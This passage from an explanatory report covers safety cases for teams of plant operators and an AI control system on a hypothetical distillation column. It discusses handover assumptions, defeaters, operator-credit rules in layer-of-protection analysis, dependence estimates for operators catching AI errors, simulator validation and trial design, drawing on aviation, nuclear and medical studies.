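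The AI system loses a sensor and offers control of the column's level back to the operators. It keeps control for one more minute, as promised. If nobody takes over, the column will overfill three minutes later. According to the safety cases, an operator accepts the task within the first minute and corrects the level within the next two, which leaves a minute to spare. But the operator takes five minutes to get back to the console, and by then the column has overfilled.

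Suppose also that an operator has to start the unit's holding mode by hand. The false guarantee then affects four of the five claims:

- The handover is unsafe because nobody takes the task.
- Losing the AI system does not lead to a safe state because nobody starts the holding mode.
- The allocation pattern is unsafe because the analysts had counted on an operator being able to intervene.
- The monitor detects the missing sensor, but its alarm sounds at an unattended console.

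Only the competence claim is still true, since either operator could have corrected the level if they had been there. Most of the argument's apparent safeguards relied on the same person being free. The automatic shutdown is the only protection left, and the team argument only assumed that it works.

If engineers record the guarantee once and link every dependent claim to it, they can trace the consequences when it proves false. They can also make the team less dependent on the guarantee. The AI system could start the holding mode itself and decline to take control of the level unless an operator had recently confirmed that they were available. An operator's absence would then usually reduce production instead of causing a leak. But if the unit stopped too often, managers might be tempted to allow more time for a response, so the engineers would have to analyse that risk too.

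### Confirmation bias and defeaters

A company that writes a safety case usually wants approval, and people who want a particular conclusion tend to notice the evidence that supports it. Bloomfield and Rushby regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of this work, and have developed a method called Assurance 2.0 to counter them.

One of its tools is the defeater, a recorded reason why a claim might be false. A defeater can target any part of the argument. The writers must either refute it or accept it as a remaining risk. They can keep refuted defeaters on file so that an assessor with the same doubt can see the answer.

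A defeater for the handover claim might be that operators accept tasks out of habit without reading the summary. The company could test this by putting an important change in the summary during simulator trials and checking whether the operators act on it. If they don't, the defeater stands and the designers have to change the handover.

Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how much each piece of evidence should change an assessor's mind. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a handover design is safe. A safe design would pass an easy trial 95% of the time, but an unsafe one would pass it 70% of the time. After a pass, the assessor's confidence should rise only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70), or 58%. If safe designs still passed a harder trial 95% of the time but unsafe ones passed it only 10% of the time, a pass would raise the assessor's confidence to 90%. A company biased towards good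 news might run the easy trial many times and never run the harder one.

Safety case writers also separate what a test measured from what the company wants to conclude. A test might show that operators accepted each of 200 simulated tasks within a minute, but the company's conclusion is that they will take over safely on a real night shift. The writers must explain why the test result supports that conclusion.

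A company could record only defeaters that are easy to refute, so people outside the company should contribute some as well. Bloomfield and Rushby also find counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion, useful. They hold that an argument is finished only when its writers cannot conceive of any new information that would change their judgement. A company could hardly meet this standard for claims about tired people or learned models, so a joint team's safety case would probably contain many accepted risks. Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, so their support for it is not independent evidence that it works.

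### Volume and complexity

Defeaters make a safety case longer, and length is already a problem in the British nuclear industry. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), the report of an independent taskforce set up by the prime minister, describes how safety cases had become longer, more complex and more technical. The taskforce warned that this might undermine their purpose because people are "unable to see the wood for the trees". Safety cases, environmental assessments and planning applications together often run to tens of thousands of pages.

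Fingleton attributes much of this to caution. Companies overcomplicate their work to avoid challenges from the regulator, and some companies and regulators rely on consultants who have little incentive to be efficient. The taskforce recommended making safety cases shorter and using them to support operation, which was their original purpose. The UK government has accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations. S&P Global reported that the chief nuclear inspector thinks the one on safety cases will require both regulators and industry to change their mindset.

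The taskforce's job was to find ways to deliver nuclear projects faster without compromising safety. Its report does not directly cite the responses it received from companies and others, partly so that people could speak openly, which makes it hard to check how widespread the problem is. Its argument about usefulness is still persuasive, because an operator cannot act on an assumption buried in thousands of pages.

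A joint team could make the problem much worse. With ten exchangeable tasks and no restrictions, the distillation unit would need a claim for each of its 1,024 patterns and 10,240 handovers. If the operators count as one member, it would also need 20 claims about competence and 2,048 about losing a member in each pattern. The total would be 13,332, excluding claims about detecting departures. If the company allowed only four named modes and any switch between them, the total would be at most 44.

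Bloomfield and Rushby expect evaluators to summarize the argument in a "sentencing statement" that briefly explains why the system is safe and where and how to use it. For the distillation unit, this could be a page at the console that lists the permitted modes, the conditions for each and what to do if nobody can accept a task.

### The dispute over frontier AI

Developers of the most advanced AI models have begun to use safety cases too, but Feakins and colleagues argue that these developers have borrowed the term without enough of the established practice. A conventional safety case follows a system from design to retirement, while those for frontier AI mostly concern whether a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aerospace, where the argument that a system is safe to use depends on how engineers reduced its risks throughout development, and only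 partly on the fact that it did not crash in tests. They also criticise a published example that cites evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks but gives no argument connecting the two.

Some AI safety researchers object to safety cases more generally. According to Feakins and colleagues, Greenblatt thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer needs only one convincing case and can then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risks throughout development, and that safety evaluation continues after release.

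This is a fair description of the method as its supporters intend it, though one of the paper's three authors, Habli, also helped to develop BIG. But the reply could be used to excuse almost any bad example as a safety case done badly. The British nuclear industry has used safety cases for sixty years, and Fingleton still found that companies were writing them too much for the regulator and too little for themselves. An authority will receive safety cases from companies with deadlines, so it needs to know how often the method goes wrong in practice.

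### Do safety cases make operations safer?

Habli and colleagues concede that conclusive evidence on this question is lacking, and it would be difficult to collect. Serious accidents are rare, and an industry that adopts safety cases after a disaster usually changes its equipment, management and inspections at about the same time. If accidents then became less frequent, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible.

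Aviation offers some indirect support. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed to verify that a system met its safety requirements, even though they mostly use fairly simple reviews and tests. The accidents came from flawed requirements, as with MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX. Testing a system against a requirement will not reveal that the requirement is wrong. An explicit argument gives an assessor a better chance of noticing the error, but that chance is smaller when the mistaken assumption follows the regulator's own guidance, as Boeing's did.

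Joint teams could provide better evidence than most systems because handovers happen so often. If a company claims that its operators accept tasks within a minute, it can check that claim against the unit's records after a few weeks. Comparisons from several plants would begin to show how accurately safety cases describe real operations, but not whether the cases prevent accidents.

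## How much can one member's check on the other be counted?

A joint team's safety case will usually rely on one member to catch the other's mistakes. If the AI system sets the heating on the hypothetical distillation unit too high, for example, an operator should notice and turn it down. Safety analysts rate such a check by the probability that it fails when needed. An operator who normally misses one mistake in ten will miss far more if whatever misled the AI system also misleads the operator.

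### Credit for responding to an alarm

Process plants commonly use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), which estimates risk to the nearest power of ten. Analysts multiply how often something goes wrong by the probability that each protection layer fails. Suppose the AI system overheats the column once in ten years, the operator fails to answer the pressure alarm one time in ten, and the automatic shutdown and the relief valve each fail one time in a hundred. The column would rupture 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 times a year, or once in a million years. Without credit for the operator, the estimate would be once in 100,000 years.

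The 0.1 for the operator is a convention. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats 0.1 as typical of a well-designed system and allows 0.01 at best, for plants that take exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. In *LOPA and Human Reliability*, the process-safety consultants Bridges and Clark (2011) put the figure at about 0.05 when every condition is good. Analysts normally round this up to 0.1.

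To claim the credit, a plant has to meet several conditions:

- The operator has time to detect the problem, diagnose it, choose a response and carry it out.
- A written guide explains the response, and operators have trained in it.
- The plant has evidence that the response works, for example from drills that each operator does about once a year.
- An operator is reliably available, and the plant has verified the workload.
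- The response does not depend on whatever caused the problem or on another protection layer.

Analysts often look for about 20 minutes between the alarm and the hazard before they credit an operator's response. In the earlier example of the lost sensor, the column overfilled four minutes after the AI system offered to return control of the level, so the operator's response would earn no credit. Working conditions also affect how often operators err. Bridges and Clark estimate that poor communication can multiply error rates by ten, and that fatigue can multiply them by up to 20. A tenfold increase would raise the operator's chance of missing an alarm from 0.05 to 0.5.

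If one member of a workgroup makes a mistake, Bridges and Clark give no credit for a check by anyone else in the group, including the supervisor, because people who work together soon come to trust each other. They normally allow an exception if distance or enough time separates the mistake and the check, or if an alarm repeats until someone responds.

They were writing about people, but an operator who has worked beside an AI system for months may come to trust it as they would a colleague. Under their rule, an operator who watches the AI system's adjustments on a shared screen would earn no credit. An operator who answers a repeating high-pressure alarm might earn credit if the alarm has its own sensor and the AI system cannot silence it or lower its priority. HSE cites industry guidance that a safety-related alarm should have the highest priority and be independent of the process control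 system. The AI system on the distillation unit would therefore have to leave any alarm for which the plant claims this credit out of its ranking.

### Dependence between two failures

LOPA mostly gives a check full credit or none. Nuclear plants use human reliability analysis, which estimates the probability of each human error that could contribute to an accident and allows for degrees of dependence between errors. One of the most widely used methods is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook. Analysts divide a job into steps, assign an error probability to each and combine the probabilities in a tree. If an error in one step makes an error in the next more likely, they increase the next step's error probability.

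THERP has five levels of dependence. In the table, N is the probability that the checker fails when the check is independent. The example assumes, for illustration, that the AI system errs once in 100 demands and that N is 0.1.

| Dependence | Probability that the checker misses the error | With N = 0.1 | Undetected errors per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.10 | 0.0010 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.145 | 0.00145 |
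| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.23 | 0.0023 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 0.0055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.010 |

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that all five formulas have the same form, *a* + (1 − *a*)*N*, where *a* is the degree of dependence. One interpretation of *a* is the share of the AI system's errors that occur alongside something, such as a false sensor reading, that keeps the operator from noticing them. The operator misses all of those errors and the usual fraction, *N*, of the others. The value of *a* is 1 in 20 for low dependence, 1 in 7 for moderate and 1 in 2 for high.

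Dependence can matter more than the operator's skill. If better training cut N from 0.1 to 0.01, an independent operator would let through 0.0001 errors per demand instead of 0.001. With high dependence, the rate would fall only from 0.0055 to 0.00505, because the operator would still miss half the errors for the shared reason.

THERP's weights are not well founded. According to Yang and Park, the handbook gives no documented basis for them and recommends revising them as data become available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. Yang and Park propose calculating the degree of dependence from experiments:

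a = (m/w − N) / (1 − N)

Here w is the number of trials in which the first action failed, and m is the number in which both failed. They tried this on student operators starting up a simulated nuclear reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the degree of dependence ranged from 20% to 100%, above THERP's moderate level in every case.

These results are preliminary because each pair had only 12 to 16 trials, and only one or two people failed both actions. Every pair in the published results had at least one double failure, so the estimates may be higher than a full set of pairs would give. Yang and Park also took N from another method instead of measuring it, and the same person performed both actions. Their formula is still useful for joint teams because it needs only two measurements: how often operators miss a fault when working independently, and how often they miss one when the AI system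 has already got it wrong.

### How often people miss an AI system's errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount other evidence. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. Most of the recent experiments come from medicine.

The study closest to control-room work took place in a simulated intensive care unit. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, asked 38 physicians to choose doses of fluid and a blood-pressure drug for patients with sepsis. The physicians could examine a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart. They gave their own doses first, then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system. Each physician saw six patients, and two of the six recommendations were unsafe.

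The physicians said they would stop 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones. In half of the unsafe cases, a researcher playing the bedside nurse then urged them to change their minds, and rarely succeeded. These results are encouraging, but the unsafe doses were extreme and the physicians had no time pressure. The researchers also asked them outright whether they would stop each recommendation, a prompt that an operator busy with other work would not get.

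*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that had much worse results. The researchers showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

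Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, cites a third experiment, in which doctors in training read electrocardiograms. Their accuracy fell from 57% to 48% when they used a system that the researchers had made inaccurate.

Yang and Park's formula can turn these results into rough estimates of dependence. The last two columns are calculations from the published results, and the researchers did not report them.

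| Participants | Usual failure rate | Failure rate when the AI was wrong | Estimated dependence | Nearest THERP level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care physicians | 10% (assumed) | 17% | 8% | Low |
| Doctors reading electrocardiograms | 43% | 52% | 16% | Moderate |
| Very experienced radiologists | 18% | 55% | 45% | High |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 19% | 75% | 69% | Above high |
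| Inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 80% | 75% | Between high and complete |

The estimate for the physicians uses an assumed failure rate because the experiment did not measure how often they would choose an unsafe dose on their own. The radiologists' usual failure rate comes from cases where the suggestion was correct. The radiologists would probably have made more mistakes with no suggestion, so their true dependence may be somewhat lower.

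Other studies report smaller numbers. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned correct estimates at a rate of about 7%, and earlier medical studies found 6% to 11%. These rates leave out AI errors that the expert would have made anyway, so they are not the probability that a checker misses an error. Under time pressure, the experts gave up correct estimates no more often, but their errors were larger when they did. This matters on a chemical plant, where operators are most likely to be short of time when the process is already going wrong.

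Automation bias may be weaker among people doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four others. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answers. Plant operators do have a stake, since they work beside the column. But the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, and most were easily misled.

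These experiments mostly show people wrong advice, which they can reject. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared the US Military Academy with the general public, could not measure whether people overlook problems that the AI fails to mention. If the AI system on the distillation unit ranks a serious alarm near the bottom of a long list, the operator may never see it. Dependence could therefore be higher for alarm ranking than for setpoint changes, which the operator can see happening.

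For an operator who supervises the AI system through a shared display, high dependence is a prudent starting assumption. Under that assumption, the operator in the worked example would catch 45% of the AI system's errors instead of 90%. Moderate dependence may be reasonable if the operator has separate instruments and enough time to use them. A company claiming low dependence should have to show it with its own operators and equipment.

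### What lowers dependence

Explanations do not seem to help much. Stein describes a randomised study of clinicians in 13 US states, in which a systematically biased AI model reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model explained its answers, the reduction was 9.1 points, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the intensive care experiment, eye-tracking of 19 physicians showed that they looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones but paid no extra attention to the explanations. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice. An AI system's explanations are therefore not enough to justify a claim of lower dependence in a safety case.

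Making people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI system's recommendation is more promising, because they can then see when the two disagree, but the evidence for it is at most suggestive. Festor and colleagues got good results with this procedure but had no comparison group that saw the recommendation first. The pathology experts had made their own estimates two weeks earlier, yet the AI's prediction influenced their final answer nearly as much as their own estimate did.

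Vicente and Matute found that people can also absorb an AI system's mistakes and keep making them after they stop using it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified tissue samples with an AI system that gave some wrong recommendations, then continued without it. Warning them about AI error reduced the effect. An operator who learned to run the column mainly by watching the AI system might therefore reach the same wrong answer as the system even when judging a situation alone.

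If operators worked out every setpoint themselves, there would be little point in having the AI system. They could instead do so only for large or unusual changes, and the design can make the check easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. Operators would probably use an independent temperature reading more if it were beside the heating control than if it were three screens away.

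Stein cites research in which teams did no better than individuals at noticing irregularities that the automation had not flagged. Personal accountability reduced both kinds of automation bias, but only when people had internalised it. Merely complying with procedures did not protect them as well. The distillation unit's two operators should therefore not count as two protection layers if both look at the same AI-ranked list.

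According to Stein, practice with deliberate failures also helps, and works better than just warning people that failures are possible. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, suggests the "wild idea" of randomly mixing good and bad advice to keep operators alert. It would be safer to try this in a simulator, because someone running a live column might act on the bad advice.

### When the AI system checks the operator

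The same formula works if the roles are reversed. If an operator errs once in 100 actions and the AI system independently misses one error in ten, about one error per 1,000 actions gets through. However, N is hard to determine for the AI system. Developers can test it on mistakes they have thought of, but the dangerous mistakes may be ones they did not anticipate.

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes how AI models given a set task left out safety-critical signals they would otherwise have reported. An AI system told to check whether an operator is following the feed-change procedure might therefore fail to mention a leak visible in the same data. A high score for catching procedural errors would not justify credit for catching anything else.

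False warnings are another problem. Suppose the AI system catches 90% of the operator's errors but also questions 5% of correct actions. In 10,000 actions with 100 errors, it would give 90 justified warnings and 495 unjustified ones. Only about 15% of the warnings would be right, and a sensible operator would soon learn to dismiss them. A warning helps only if the operator accepts it, so the probability that the check fails must include the chance that the operator ignores a correct warning. The designers could let the AI system block the operator's commands instead, but a mistaken block could stop the operator from dealing with a real emergency.

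### Causes that affect both members

Automation bias lets one member's failure influence the other, but both can also fail from a shared cause. If the distillation unit's level gauge reads too low, the AI system may let the column overfill, and the operator, who sees the same reading, will find nothing wrong. If the high-level alarm uses that gauge too, it will not sound. Even an alert, experienced operator who is sceptical of AI could miss the problem.

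Displays can have the same effect, for example when a screen shows the setpoint the AI system requested instead of the valve's actual position. In the student-operator data, Yang and Park found that dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different areas of the interface, which may indicate roughly how much a shared display matters.

Shared training is harder to spot. An AI system trained on records of past operation may have picked up the operators' bad habits, in which case the operators would see nothing odd in its mistakes. If the operators and the AI system trained on the same simulator, both could have learned the simulator's errors about the real column. A second AI model would not be an independent check on the first if the developers trained both on the same records.

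Engineers already have ways to deal with common causes of equipment failure. For protective systems, HSE recommends physical separation and different technology, manufacturers or software. It also expects companies to consider shared power supplies and maintenance procedures. On the distillation unit, a second level gauge that works on a different principle and feeds only the operator's alarm would remove one important shared cause. Adding the gauge may improve safety more than another day of training in supervising AI.

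Analysts can also quantify the effect of shared causes. Suppose they find that 20% of the AI system's errors start with data that would mislead the operator too. With N at 0.1, the operator misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%, of the errors. At one AI error per 100 demands, 0.0028 errors per demand get through, even if the operator has no automation bias. Such bias would raise the figure further, and so would rare or confusing situations, because they are difficult for both members. Analysts should therefore estimate the operator's N from the cases in which the AI system tends to fail, because an average over ordinary shifts would be too optimistic.

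### Are the methods valid for work with AI?

Bye, of the Halden research project on nuclear human factors in Norway, thinks existing human reliability methods can still be used. Most modern ones start from the person's role, and he suggests that AI may not introduce kinds of failure beyond those of other automation. His unresolved questions include whether people can still intervene after long periods of monitoring and whether AI will bring unexpected common causes of failure.

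His argument is persuasive for a single human action, such as answering an alarm within ten minutes. An analyst can ask about time, training, workload and displays whether or not AI caused the problem. The argument is weaker for checks between team members, where the AI system's pattern of errors affects how likely the person is to catch them. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026), which proposes simulating control-room teams with language models, similarly criticizes the established methods because they model an individual operator carrying out a predefined task and have no built-in way to represent team interaction.

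The older methods also come from a different working environment. *NuHF Claw* (2026), a proposal for AI support in nuclear control rooms, notes that THERP's developers designed it mainly for analogue control rooms and that methods have lagged behind the move to digital ones. It considers the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's newer IDHEAS method technology-neutral. But even a technology-neutral method needs error data for each technology it is used to assess.

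The NRC's companion method for dependence, IDHEAS-DEP, is a better starting point than THERP's fixed weights. Analysts first determine how two human failures are related and whether they are independent or completely dependent. For cases in between, they can make a quick, rough estimate or a more detailed one that considers how the first failure changes the conditions for the second. For example, if the AI system mishandles the heating and then hands control back to the operator, the operator has less time and more alarms than usual, so the analyst can increase the operator's error probability. The method is for pairs of human failures, so an analyst would have to extend it to cover a failure by an AI system.

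Even without AI, a lack of validated models and data is a general obstacle to accurate results, according to Levine (2025) in *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*. A page on a personal website, *human reliability analysis*, says that no empirical error rates exist for nuclear operators working with language-model advisers. That is a weak source for such a broad claim, but the medical experiments cannot supply such rates, because their estimates of dependence range from 8% to 75%.

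A plant could collect the missing figures in a simulator by introducing AI errors without warning and comparing how often operators miss the same faults with and without the AI system. Even if operators caught all of 30 independent AI errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, with 95% confidence. To support a claim that the rate is at most 1%, they would have to catch about 300 in a row, and the plant might have to repeat the trials if the AI system's errors or the display changed.

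## How can a joint team be tested before approval?

A company has to test its operators and the AI system together to learn how often the operators catch the system's mistakes. The closest existing procedure is integrated system validation, which the nuclear industry uses to test crews and equipment in a simulator. It dates from the 1990s and assumes a fixed division of work, but most of its steps would suit a joint team.

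### Integrated system validation

US applicants follow the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711), whose newest edition as of April 2025 was Revision 3, from 2012. The reasoning behind it comes from *Integrated System Validation* (1997), in which O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues reject the older practice of validating a complex system by showing that its components are reliable. Their reason is much the same as the one hazard analysts have for starting with the whole system.

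A validation puts the burden of proof on the applicant because it starts by assuming that the system's performance is unacceptable. A weak test therefore counts against the design. In an ordinary experiment, the starting assumption is that two designs perform equally well, and a small or careless experiment tends to fail to disprove that assumption.

The applicant first chooses the scenarios. NRC reviewers expect them to cover a range of plant conditions, from start-up to major accidents, as well as the tasks people perform and circumstances that tend to cause errors, such as fatigue. Several of the expected situations are relevant to AI, including those in which operators must monitor automatic systems that are important to risk, take over from automatic control, hand over at the end of a shift or cope with a burst of signals after a long quiet period. The applicant should not favour scenarios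 that are easy to run, that follow a textbook accident or that are likely to end well.

The crews should be licensed operators with the same range of age, skill and experience as the plant's staff. The guide excludes designers, anyone who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews chosen because they perform well. The applicant should also consider testing crews of the minimum permitted size. Crews train until their performance stops improving, but they must not rehearse the test scenarios.

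The testers may work for the applicant but must have had no part in the design. They check that the simulator matches the control room, including the noise and the delay before a reading appears. They also script replies for colleagues who play technicians or managers on the telephone, since an improvised answer could give away the fault. Before testing the crews, they run a pilot test with other operators. They then give each crew a similar range of scenarios in a varied order.

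For each scenario, the applicant decides in advance what to measure and what result is good enough. The criterion may come from an engineering calculation, the performance of existing control rooms or expert judgement. Some measures determine whether the design passes, while diagnostic measures help explain why a crew struggled. On the hypothetical distillation unit, a run might fail if the column's level rose above a set height, while the operators' workload ratings might be diagnostic. The NRC also expects a margin for error, because performance may vary more in service than in the test.

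When a crew misses a criterion, the applicant records a "human engineering discrepancy". If a pass/fail measure revealed it, the applicant has to resolve it before the design is acceptable. Changing the design can also weaken the evidence from the other runs. Suppose one of 60 runs fails, the designers change a display, and the crew passes on the second attempt. The applicant cannot claim 60 successes out of 60, because 59 of them came from the old design. It has to repeat those 59 runs or explain why the new display could not have affected them.

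John O'Hara reviewed the procedure's gaps in a paper for a Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) workshop, published in the NEA's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017). He found no specific guidance on how many crews to test and thought the number of scenarios needed further research. A single plant has few crews to spare, and those who helped with the design cannot take part. He also found the guidance on measuring teamwork insufficient and suggested measuring operators' trust as plants become more automated. All these gaps would be more serious for a joint team.

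### Tests for a changing division of work

A crew's response to a fault can depend on who holds which task, so testers have to control the allocation of tasks as well as the plant's condition. They should also force handovers at bad moments. On the distillation unit, the AI system might offer the heating back while one operator is on the telephone and the other is answering an alarm. In other runs, an operator might give the AI system a task just before a sensor fails, or both operators might refuse an offer. Testers could check whether operators understand a task they have accepted by pausing the simulator and asking each one separately who has the heating, what the AI system last did with it and what will happen next. If the operators disagree about who has the heating, the handover has failed even if the column is still stable. But pausing also gives operators time to think, and O'Hara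 noted that measuring awareness during a scenario can affect that awareness, so testers could leave some runs uninterrupted.

The NRC already expects tests with failed or degraded automation, and in December 2025 it published further guidance for reviewers, *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (O'Hara, Gunther and colleagues, 2025). For a joint team, the tests should include failures that are hard to notice, such as a frozen AI system, slow responses or an input that disappears without an alarm. Some of these failures should come after several hours of quiet running, because a crew that meets a failure near the start of a 30-minute scenario would still be fresh and expecting trouble.

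Wrong but plausible AI output is the hardest thing to test fairly. Crude errors are too easy to catch, so testers should use mistakes that the real system has made on recorded plant data. If every run contains an error, operators soon learn to check everything, but if only one run in ten does, collecting 60 responses to errors takes 600 runs. Testers could use fewer runs by having the AI system make 40 setpoint changes in each run, one of them wrong. Some runs would still need to have no errors, so that operators don't learn to expect one per run.

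Crews also develop different habits. One crew might let the AI system control the heating whenever it offers, while another might hand over control only on quiet nights. Testers need some runs in which crews divide the work as they like, to show which patterns they prefer, and others in which crews must use patterns they avoid. Testers should report each crew's results separately, because a good average can hide one crew that never reads the handover summary. A few days in a simulator will not reveal every habit, since some take months to form.

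Testing in phases would make this programme more manageable. According to NEA, the designers of two large pressurised-water reactors, the APWR and the APR1400, validated them at several points during design. The designers of a joint team could test the wording and timing of handovers early, using a simple program in place of the AI system. The final phase would still need the actual version of the AI system, and the company would have to justify combining results from different phases.

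### Do teams outperform their members?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), though it usually performed better than people without AI.

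The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. When people outperformed the AI, the combination tended to do better than either alone, but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person tended to make the result worse. People who outperformed the AI were presumably better at judging when to accept its answer.

These experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and few of them divided a job into subtasks as a joint team does. Chen and colleagues describe a similar limitation in an earlier review of 76 studies of human-autonomy teaming, most of which took place in laboratories and had limited relevance to real work. So the average of −0.23 does not predict how a team will perform in a control room, but it does show that a company cannot add up the separate test results of a team's members and present the total as the team's performance.

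Newer experiments with language models had similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored much higher than either group. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 members of the British public to identify the likely cause of described symptoms. The models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a group without them. Participants often left out details that the model needed, or missed the right answer in its reply.

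In a safety case, the average can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose the AI system controls the distillation column slightly better alone, because operators make unnecessary corrections, but once in a thousand nights an operator prevents an overfill that the AI system would have caused. Removing the operator would reduce the average temperature error but allow more overfills. Testers should run the same scenarios with the operators alone, the AI system alone and the whole team, and score dangerous outcomes separately from routine ones. If the team does no better than the AI system alone on the dangerous scenarios, the company has no evidence for counting the operator as a safeguard.

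### A randomised trial of a whole workflow

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden has gone further than any of these experiments by comparing two complete ways of working on real patients. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening or screening with AI. In the standard arm, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI arm, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also gave the radiologists decision support.

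*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the trial's interim safety analysis, which covered the first 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the standard arm, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They recalled 2.2% of women for further tests, compared with 2.0% in the standard arm, and the rate of false positives was 1.5% in both. The researchers concluded only that detection had not declined.

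The later results are stronger. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a 29% increase, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive but had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests that the increase was not just in harmless cancers.

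The most important result for safety is the number of interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds after a clear result. The AI arm had 12% fewer. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers had designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a set margin, and it did show that. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both arms.

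MASAI tested the software, the radiologists and the rule for dividing their work as a combination, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from each, and the result may not hold for a different arrangement. Researchers have also tested a different arrangement, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result and the software acts as an independent third reader. The software therefore does not influence the radiologists' own judgement, but the arrangement saves no reading time. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement also improved on conventional reading in an earlier study.

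A software update can change the arrangement even if the rule stays the same. MASAI used version 1.7 of the program Transpara. In Norwegian data, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 1.7 gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers detected by screening, while version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the newer version would have sent more of those cancers to two radiologists. That is probably an improvement, but the workflow would differ slightly from the one the trial tested.

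Much of the method would carry over to continuous control. A company could fix the software version, randomly assign simulator sessions to the existing way of working or to the joint team, and compare outcomes that matter, such as how often the column leaves its safe range. It could also set a margin beforehand for how much worse than the existing crew would be unacceptable. This fits the NRC's rule that a weak test should count against the applicant.

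The numbers would not carry over so easily. Misreading one mammogram does not change the next, so a trial can treat each woman as a nearly separate case. On a distillation column, too much heating at two o'clock determines what the operator faces at ten past. A thousand setpoint changes in one night are therefore much closer to one test than to a thousand. A mammogram also doesn't change while the radiologist thinks, and nobody in MASAI had to take over a reading halfway through.

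Random assignment is also complicated in a control room because operators who work with the AI system on Monday may copy its habits on Tuesday, when they are supposed to be the comparison group. Testers could use separate crews for the two arms, but then they would need more crews. They may also have no accidents to count. MASAI had several hundred cancers, but a plant may run for decades without the accident that its safety case is about.

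### How many runs are enough?

A joint team that fails an average of once in 20 simulator runs still has a 4.6% chance (0.95^60) of completing 60 runs without a failure. That result therefore rules out only failure rates much above 1 in 20.

The same calculation gives a general rule. If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* independent passes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate consistent with *n* passes at 95% confidence, which is about 3/*n*. To support a claimed failure rate of no more than 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. At eight one-hour runs a day, one simulator would take more than ten years to complete them.

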